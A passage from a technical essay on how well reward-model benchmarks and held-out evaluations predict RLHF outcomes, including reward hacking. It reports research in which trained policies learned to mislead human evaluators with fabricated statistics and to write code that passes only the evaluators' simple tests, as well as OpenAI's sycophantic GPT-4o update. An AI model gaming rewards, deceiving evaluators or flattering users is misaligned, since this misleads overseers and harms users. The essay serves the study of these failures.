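Malik and colleagues trace the failures to two kinds of mismatch. Three reward models started from Llama Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu line. Two others had trained on Skywork data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. All five did worse than the nine well-trained reward models that matched the policy in both respects. Those nine had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7, in an order that did not clearly follow the benchmark scores. The reward models deliberately trained on flipped preferences did badly on both measures.

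Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for successful reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model family instead of downloading that reward model. Their PPO figures may also overstate how well some reward models work, because they report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

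Task scores also don't directly measure what people want. Frick and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, against human preferences by training policies with different reward models and having people vote on the policies' answers. But they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. The set of responses was fixed, so the reward models never had to judge what a changing policy wrote. In the 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, accuracy on the human-preference part of this benchmark had a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with the policies' average task score. This isn't quite a fair test, because the policies weren't scored by human votes.

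### Nearly equal scores and opposite outcomes

Many newer proxies are AI judges, language models that compare two responses and write a verdict, often after some reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two open judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, 65.2% and 65.1%). It then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, under the same settings. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of math, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

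Lai and colleagues looked for the difference in the judges' written reasons. In one of their illustrations, a user upset about a presentation that went badly gets one kind response and one clinical one. A judge correctly prefers the kind response, but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each comparison and check whether the judges' reasons matched. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

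They also trained their own judges and compared benchmark scores with policy results across the whole group. Ordinary accuracy correlated with the results at only 0.22 to 0.38. When they counted a verdict as correct only if the reason matched too, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96.

This measure is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Lai and colleagues report no repeat runs, and their small group of judges included some they had trained to give matching reasons. In a group that small, a single collapsed policy can have a large effect on the correlation. A judge's written reason also may not be what determined its verdict. The comparison between the two judges is more convincing as a counterexample, because it shows that judges with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks can lead to very different results.

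### More accurate judges, worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the more accurate judge can be systematically wrong. They studied short-story writing with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge they had trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It was correct on 79% of new pairs. They used two methods to train the smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. "Answer-only" judges learned from labeled examples to give a verdict immediately. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

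The thinking judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the answer-only judges at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices between them. They tested eight combinations of policy size and judge size. In seven of the eight, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold standard. The average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67% in direct comparisons. The exception used the smallest policy.

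The same thing happened within a single training run for a thinking judge. The judge's benchmark accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy.

The evidence for this result is limited. Raychev and colleagues trained one policy per judge in each setting, so their 95% intervals don't include variation between training runs. Even without that variation, only five of the eight leads had intervals above zero. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the study can't show that reasoning itself was the problem. It also covers only creative writing and one model family.

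A more serious doubt concerns the gold standard, which was also an answer-only judge and may have favored some of the same qualities as the answer-only proxies. When Raychev and colleagues used a different and much larger judge to compare the best policies in two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side's best policy began with the same line, which few readers would call good creative writing.

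The study shows that a judge's accuracy can fail to predict how well the resulting policy will be rated. The same gold standard was used to label the accuracy test and to rate the finished policies, yet a developer who chose the more accurate judge would usually have ended up with the lower-rated policy. The study doesn't establish that answer-only judges lead to better stories.

Larger differences in accuracy were more informative. An untrained 4-billion-parameter thinking judge agreed with the gold standard 60% of the time and the trained version 83%, and the trained version's policy reached a peak of 803 Elo, against 542. (By the end of the run, though, it had fallen to 501 and was behind.)

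### An accurate reward model can make training slow

One reason for the weak link is that accuracy ignores the distances between scores, which matter in reinforcement learning. In a simple model of the policy, where each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, that determines its probability, training changes the logit at the rate

probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

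Suppose a tutoring model answers a question clearly half the time and confusingly half the time, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model gives a clear answer 1.00, a confusing answer 0.98 and gibberish −1, so it ranks every pair correctly. In policy gradient training, the logit of a clear answer grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The average is about 0.99, so the rate is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Another reward model gives a clear answer 1, a confusing answer −1 and gibberish 0. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, since gibberish should rank last, but the average reward is about 0, so the rate is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 100 times as fast. Training is slower with the first reward model because nearly all of its scale separates gibberish, which the policy hardly ever writes, from the other two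 answers.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this in terms of reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

if everything else stays the same. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate one gives a high score to a good response.

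Razin and colleagues tested the theory by compressing the distances between a gold reward model's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance. They compared it with five ordinary reward models whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was between 59% and 66%, after putting all the scores on a common scale. The perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the six proxies, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative sign is partly an artifact of including the artificial proxy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

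High reward variance speeds up training but doesn't ensure that the gold reward improves. In another of their experiments, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest proxy gains, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce corresponding gold gains. Training with less accurate reward models also tends to level off sooner in long runs, and the gold reward may then fall. How much variance affects training speed also depends on the algorithm. GRPO, another common algorithm, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would cancel most of the slowdown in the tutoring example.

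Variance also helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-n better, since compressing the scores doesn't affect best-of-n. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Because variance depends on the policy, a reward model that widely separates one policy's typical responses may give another policy's responses nearly equal scores, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

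### Some errors do more harm than others

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate formula to show that some errors hardly affect training and some even help. If a response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average, training generally makes the response less likely anyway, so the error usually does no damage unless the response was one of the best available. Errors on very unlikely responses can also be harmless under certain conditions.

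The helpful errors are those that score mediocre responses too low. Suppose the best response to a prompt is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and everything else is worth −1. The average is −0.44. If the proxy is exactly right, the logit of the best response grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 ≈ 0.014 and that of the mediocre one at 0.3 × 1.24 ≈ 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy moves toward the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has an above-average reward, so the policy moves directly toward it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response starts out rare enough. A benchmark would still count the proxy's low score as an error whenever it compared the mediocre response with a bad one.

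They used this analysis to design a "harm-aware" accuracy. Ordinary accuracy marks a test item wrong if any rejected response scores at least as high as the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy still counts such an item as correct if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average reward for the prompt, because training would be unlikely to reinforce them. For example, the item counts as correct if the average is 0, the preferred response scores −0.5, and the rejected one scores −0.2. Calculating the average requires sampling from the policy, so the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

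Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four small language models and 13 reward models, running reinforcement learning three times for each combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gold gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to test items with probable responses didn't consistently improve the predictions.

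These correlations are low even though the main test used prompts from the policy's own training set, which should have made prediction easier. They are also well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The studies' different algorithms and policies may contribute to the gap, but another likely reason is the choice of reward models. Shang and colleagues chose 13 with a wide range of benchmark scores, while Wen and colleagues trained ten near-copies with different amounts of label noise. Developers choosing among public reward models are in a similar position to Shang and colleagues.

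### Benchmarks can screen out poor candidates

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much their candidates varied in quality, because a correlation is usually higher across a wide range. The 113 reward models that gave the 0.87 correlation for best-of-16 ranged from very poor to excellent, while the judges in *R-Align* all scored between about 73% and 76% accuracy on one of the benchmarks. A benchmark that separates bad reward models from decent ones but can't rank the decent ones would produce a high correlation in the wide group and a low one in the narrow group.

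Benchmarks are therefore most useful for screening out poor candidates. A very low score is good evidence against a reward model, as with those Malik and colleagues trained on flipped preferences. A high score is a reason to keep considering a candidate, but a lead of a few points over another is little reason to prefer it for reinforcement learning.

Developers can shorten the list of reward models further without training a policy. They can check whether each one shares the policy's model family and training prompts, test it on comparisons between good responses and middling ones, and measure its reward variance on the policy's own responses. Measuring the variance doesn't require gold labels.

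The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much screening reward models improves the policy. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score would have raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 54.5. Picking at random from the nine reward models that scored at least 45 and matched the policy would have raised it to about 60.1 on average. This comparison benefits from hindsight, since Malik and colleagues discovered in these same runs that matching matters.

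## What does a held-out evaluation of the optimized policy show?

A developer who has the resources for a training run can train a policy against the proxy and have independent judges compare its answers with the base policy's, rather than predict the result from benchmark scores. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed test set, because the answers come from the optimized policy. If training raises the rate of invented medical studies from one answer in 1,000 to one in ten, the judges will probably see one within the first few dozen answers.

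### The procedure

The developer first sets aside some prompts and keeps them out of the training data for both the proxy and the policy. After training, the base policy and the optimized policy each answer every one of these prompts. Judges who played no part in training see each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which, and pick the better one. The optimized policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A win rate of 50% means the judges saw no overall improvement.

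The judges have to be independent of the proxy, since the policy was trained to score well on it. The prompts should resemble those that users will send. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a harder evaluation that also tests whether the gains carry over to prompts of a different kind from those in training.

Some evaluations compare each policy with a fixed set of reference answers. This is convenient when there are many policies, but the developer has to estimate two win rates to compare two policies. If the policies are close in quality, detecting the same difference takes about four times as many judgments as comparing them directly.

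### Human ratings of over-optimized summaries

In an early example from OpenAI, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used PPO to train a series of policies against an early version of this model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the base policy than others. Human labelers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

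Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell well below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. A developer who had evaluated only a lightly optimized policy would have seen a clear success and no sign of the later decline.

The final policies were trained with a later reward model. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. The summaries had also become longer. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the win rate of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

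Recent human evaluations use the same basic design. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a blind comparison between a policy trained by reinforcement learning and its base policy on 150 examples. The annotators' majority verdict favored the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the base policy in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The annotators weren't experts, and the paper treats the result as a check on its automatic scores. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), experts' blind comparisons on 1,000 search queries agreed with the gains the reward system had reported. Both results are good evidence that people could see the improvement, but they concern finished policies, so they don't show how much more optimization would have made the proxies unreliable.

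### Judges other than people

Some tasks have an objective outcome. *SeekJudge* (2026) covers agents that operate desktop applications. A reward model decides whether the agent completed its task, and a rule-based check gives a second verdict. With one reward model, CUAJudge, the pass rate rose 25.0 points more when judged by the reward model than when judged by the rules. With SeekJudge, the paper's own reward model, the difference was 4.2 points. These tasks were used in training, so a held-out evaluation would apply the same rules to new tasks.

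Where no such check exists, a stronger model can serve as a synthetic gold standard, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. This makes thousands of comparisons practical, but the result depends on which model judges and what it is asked. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a checklist of criteria for each prompt as the reward. Strong judges that applied the checklist preferred the trained policy, but those that compared the answers without it preferred the base policy. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the checklists rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Held-out judges should therefore be asked which answer is better overall, because applying the proxy's criteria can't reveal problems that those criteria leave out.

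Changing the judge can also change the win rate substantially. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports win rates for the same trained summarization policies under several AI judges. The best method's win rate was 60% with one judge, 79% with another and 44% with a third. But the two judges that scored all five training methods ranked them in the same order. In that experiment, at least, AI judges were more reliable for ranking policies than for deciding whether a policy met a fixed threshold.

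A held-out evaluation does not require a stronger judge. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the model used for training scoring the policies higher.

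This split method detects errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share. If the annotators tended to prefer long answers, both reward models will learn that preference, and a policy that pads its answers will score well on both. A low score from the second reward model is therefore a clear warning, but a high score is only modest evidence that people would like the answers.

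### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the true win rate is 50% plus a small difference d. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² ≈ 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 in the brackets comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison whose two outcomes are equally likely.

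| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. The 150 examples in the human evaluation above were enough because the effect was large (76 wins to 13 losses). A small sample is much less informative when the result is close to even. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports that an AI judge preferred the trained policy on 508 of 999 prompts and the base policy on 491, and concludes that training did not degrade general quality. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate is about 48% to 54%, so the data are also compatible with a slight decline. Ruling out a 2-point decline takes about 4,900 comparisons, as does detecting a 2-point improvement.

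As with a fixed test set, the items have to be independent, so ten people rating the same pair of answers provide much less information about the policy than ten people rating ten different pairs.

### Failures that an average hides

A policy can have a good win rate and still do much worse on some prompts. If training makes 70% of answers slightly better and 30% much worse, the policy wins 70% of comparisons even though users may be worse off overall. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports the share of outputs that scored lower after reinforcement learning than before. It also reports the share of exploits among cases where the proxy preferred the new output. If that share is higher than the share among all outputs, the proxy's reported gains come disproportionately from exploits.

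Rare disasters, such as the medical assistant's one lethal dose in 10,000 answers, are harder to measure. An evaluation with 4,900 comparisons has a 39% chance of including such an answer. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures. At three minutes per answer, an expert would need 1,500 hours to check them.

Even then, a policy that is safe enough may not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of producing 30,000 answers without a failure. To give such a policy an 80% chance of passing at the same level of confidence, the evaluators would have to check about 195,000 answers and allow up to 12 failures.

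These numbers are large, but they don't grow with optimization strength, unlike those given by the 3e^K rule for tests on the base policy's answers. A clean sample of 30,000 answers from the optimized policy supports the same bound however far that policy has moved from the base policy.

### What a pass supports

Passing a held-out evaluation is direct evidence that these judges consider the policy's answers better, at this optimization strength and on prompts like those tested. That may be all a developer needs to decide whether to release the policy. The proxy might still have serious flaws, but they don't harm the policy's users if the policy doesn't exploit them.

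A developer who wants to reuse the proxy needs evidence from more than one policy. A longer run could pass the turning point that Stiennon and colleagues found, and a different base policy could start close to exploits that the first one never reached. Even a second run with the same settings and a different random seed may produce a policy that behaves differently, so the evaluation should cover several runs if the claim is about the proxy or the training recipe.

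A policy can still beat the base policy after it has passed its best point. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where a weak AI judge applied the checklists, the policy's score on an independent health benchmark peaked after 200 training steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain over the base policy. The final policy would still have passed a comparison with the base policy, so detecting the decline required repeated measurement during training.

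### A failure has more than one possible cause

Suppose the optimized policy wins only 45% of comparisons. The proxy may have rewarded the wrong things, or the optimizer may have damaged the policy, for example because the learning rate was too high. Wen and colleagues point out that evaluating the final policy can't distinguish between these explanations.

A useful control is to train another policy directly on the gold reward, with the same base policy, prompts and settings. If that run succeeds where the proxy run failed, the problem is probably the proxy. If both fail, the problem is probably the optimizer, the base policy or the prompts. A developer who has calculated the share of the achievable gain has already done this control run. If the runs use a fixed KL penalty, the two rewards should be on a common scale.

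Training on human ratings is usually too expensive, but best-of-n sampling with the same proxy is a cheaper check. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so a training fault can't affect it. If the judges like the answers that best-of-n selects but dislike the ones that reinforcement learning produces, the optimizer may be at fault. The check isn't conclusive, because the proxy may have flaws that best-of-n is too weak to exploit.

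Another control is to train on a random reward, such as a coin toss for each answer. This reward doesn't favor any kind of answer, so if the policy changes systematically, something other than the reward must be the cause.

| Proxy run | Gold-reward run | Random-reward run | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better, or worse | Improves | Flat | The proxy rewards the wrong things |
| No better | No better | Flat | The settings, prompts or base policy prevent learning even from a good reward |
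| Worse | Worse | Worse | The optimizer damages the policy whatever the reward |
| Improves | Improves | Flat | The proxy supplies useful information |
| Improves | Improves | Improves about as much as with the proxy | The gain is little evidence for the proxy |

### Policies that improved under random rewards

The last row of the table describes a real case. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model that started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random with a probability of one half raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

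Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code, and those answers were correct more often than the rest. After training on random rewards, that share rose to as high as 95.6%. Starting the model's answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

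Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of a habit under random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise by 10 points, while a token at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. They argue that this favors what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance instead of improving consistently.

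Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It never did this on a newer benchmark. When Wu and colleagues trained it on freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

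Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than these evaluations did, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated untrained one. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from learning the test's answer format.

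Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the optimizers. Performance stayed flat with RLoo and REBEL, which closely follow the true gradient of the expected reward. With PPO and GRPO, performance could rise or fall considerably, and GRPO improved the policy with one random seed and made it worse with another. An optimizer can therefore cause a policy to fail its evaluation even when the reward doesn't favor bad answers.

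In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, and report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, since a strong model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that this can't be the full explanation. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after it began training on more specialized data. They trained each version 16 times on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. The test problems were synthetic, so memorized benchmark answers are an unlikely explanation. The results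 also varied greatly between runs, so a single control run can be badly misleading. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as still open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But a developer can use the control without knowing the cause, since all of these explanations attribute the gain to the base policy, the optimizer or the test rather than the reward.

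The finding also exposes a weakness in using the share of the achievable gain to judge a proxy. The reward for wrong answers captured 24.1 of 29.1 points, or 83%, which would make it look like an excellent proxy, but the random reward captured 74%. If the gain is measured from the random-reward run instead of the base policy, the share for wrong answers falls to 2.7 of 7.7 points, or 35%, and a difference of 2.7 points on 500 problems could easily be chance.

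The corrected share is only a rough guide, because the gains from a useful reward and from a strengthened habit may overlap. Before training, developers can reduce the problem by giving the base policy its best prompt and answer format and by testing it on questions written after its training data cutoff. *Spurious Rewards* tested its models on AIME 2025, a competition held after all of their training data cutoffs. Weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

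## When can the gold standard itself be trusted?

A held-out evaluation can't detect an error that its judges and the proxy both make. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite invented medical studies, and the judges, who have two minutes per answer, believe the citations. Training then produces more invented studies, the proxy score and the judges' approval both rise, and the developer concludes that the proxy works.

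Extending the bell-curve model that Gao and colleagues used for a noisy proxy shows how large this effect can be. Give the gold standard an error of its own which, like the proxy's, doesn't depend on the outcome people want. The real gain is still the proxy gain multiplied by Var(outcome) / Var(proxy), but

gain reported by the gold standard = proxy gain × (Var(outcome) + Cov(errors)) / Var(proxy)

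Cov(errors) is the covariance of the two errors, which is zero if they are unrelated and positive if they tend to go in the same direction. In the earlier case, the outcome and the proxy's error have equal variances, here 1 each, so a proxy gain of 2 points brings a real gain of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the average gain measured by the gold standard is also 1 point, however noisy the gold standard is. The measured gain rises to 1.5 points if the covariance is 0.5, and to the full 2 points if the gold standard makes exactly the same errors as the proxy. Collecting more ratings averages out the noise but not the shared error, so a noisy judge whose errors are unrelated to the proxy's can be a better check than a precise judge that shares them.

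In the model, the gold standard's errors stay the same when the policy changes, but in practice they may not. A gold standard can therefore be trusted only if it is accurate on the optimized policy's outputs, its errors are independent of the proxy's, and it has not been used to train the policy or to choose among policies.

### Learned gold standards

Many experiments use a large reward model as the gold standard. Researchers usually validate it on held-out comparisons from the same dataset as its training data, as Raychev and colleagues did with their judge of short stories. Its accuracy is therefore measured on ordinary outputs.

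A gold model may be only slightly more accurate than the proxy it is used to judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used a large reward model to evaluate policies trained with smaller ones. On a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the large model's accuracy was 71.5%, and the best size of smaller model averaged 69.2%. Neither figure measures accuracy on the outputs of a heavily optimized policy.

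The "true" reward model in the language model task of Laidlaw and colleagues was itself hackable, though policies trained on the smaller proxy may never have encountered its errors. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the "true" reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The large drop is fairly convincing, because optimization searches for answers that a reward model overrates, and these answers still scored badly on the "true" model. The small rise is more doubtful, since it could come from answers that both models overrate.

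A developer can test a learned gold standard by having people label some of the optimized policy's outputs and measuring the gold standard's accuracy against those labels. This test helps only if people can judge the outputs correctly.

### People who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two tasks that had known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. In the second, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

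The team then used PPO to train the models against proxies for human approval. For the questions, they tried a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

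Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged answers to 250 questions and programs for 250 programming problems, some produced before training and some after. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgments, and didn't know which policy had produced each output.

| Task and proxy | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
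|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems that both policies got wrong. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have passed all three policies. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

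The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they weren't making less effort. The optimizer wasn't at fault either, because training policies directly on correctness improved correctness. The wrong outputs that remained also misled people far less often.

The trained policies became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might switch answers partway through its argument, which was easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. One evaluator cited its invented statistics as a reason to agree. The wrong programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test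 the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The base policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was much easier to find.

The programming result partly reflects the design of the proxy. The team built the two-test reward to imitate how people check programs, so the evaluators' verdicts correlated more strongly with it (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The Chatbot Arena reward model is stronger evidence, because wrong answers became more convincing by about the same amount even though nobody designed that model to copy these evaluators' habits.

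The experiment shows that an evaluator's error rate on the base policy's outputs can't be assumed to hold for the optimized policy. It covers two tasks, small models and short time limits, and the evaluators could only call an output right or wrong. It doesn't show how often people are misled when they have an hour, or when they know the subject well.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

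The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably added to the problem because they can favor agreeable answers.

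Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

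The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a policy trained on those ratings will flatter them and then do well in the test. The test's other metrics, including side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, also depended largely on what users liked at the time. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

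OpenAI then decided that issues such as hallucination, deception and personality could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to weigh hands-on testing more heavily.

The expert testers had an advantage over the A/B test, because nobody had trained the model on their impressions. But we can't learn much from one correct warning about how reliable such impressions are. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt something was off about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers say this about most updates, their warning was weak evidence, and a company that always obeyed such warnings would rarely launch anything. When testers and an A/B test disagree, it's better to find out what the testers noticed and measure it. A few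 dozen conversations in which users describe bad plans might have been enough here.

### Reward models that share errors

A developer who can't find one independent judge might use an ensemble, in which several reward models score each response and the developer combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the median. If only one model scores a response too high, the others can offset the error. In 2023, Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization, based on experiments in which a larger reward model supplied the preference labels.

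How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors overlap. If k reward models each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five models reduces the error variance to a fifth of one model's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of models can reduce it below 50%.

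Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on real human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses to a summarization or assistant prompt, they chose different ones more than half the time.

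Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated the same responses, while those from different runs gave these responses much lower scores. Bai and colleagues used a split-data check, in which one reward model trains the policy and another scores it. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models shared the same pretraining, so the check may have understated the overrating.

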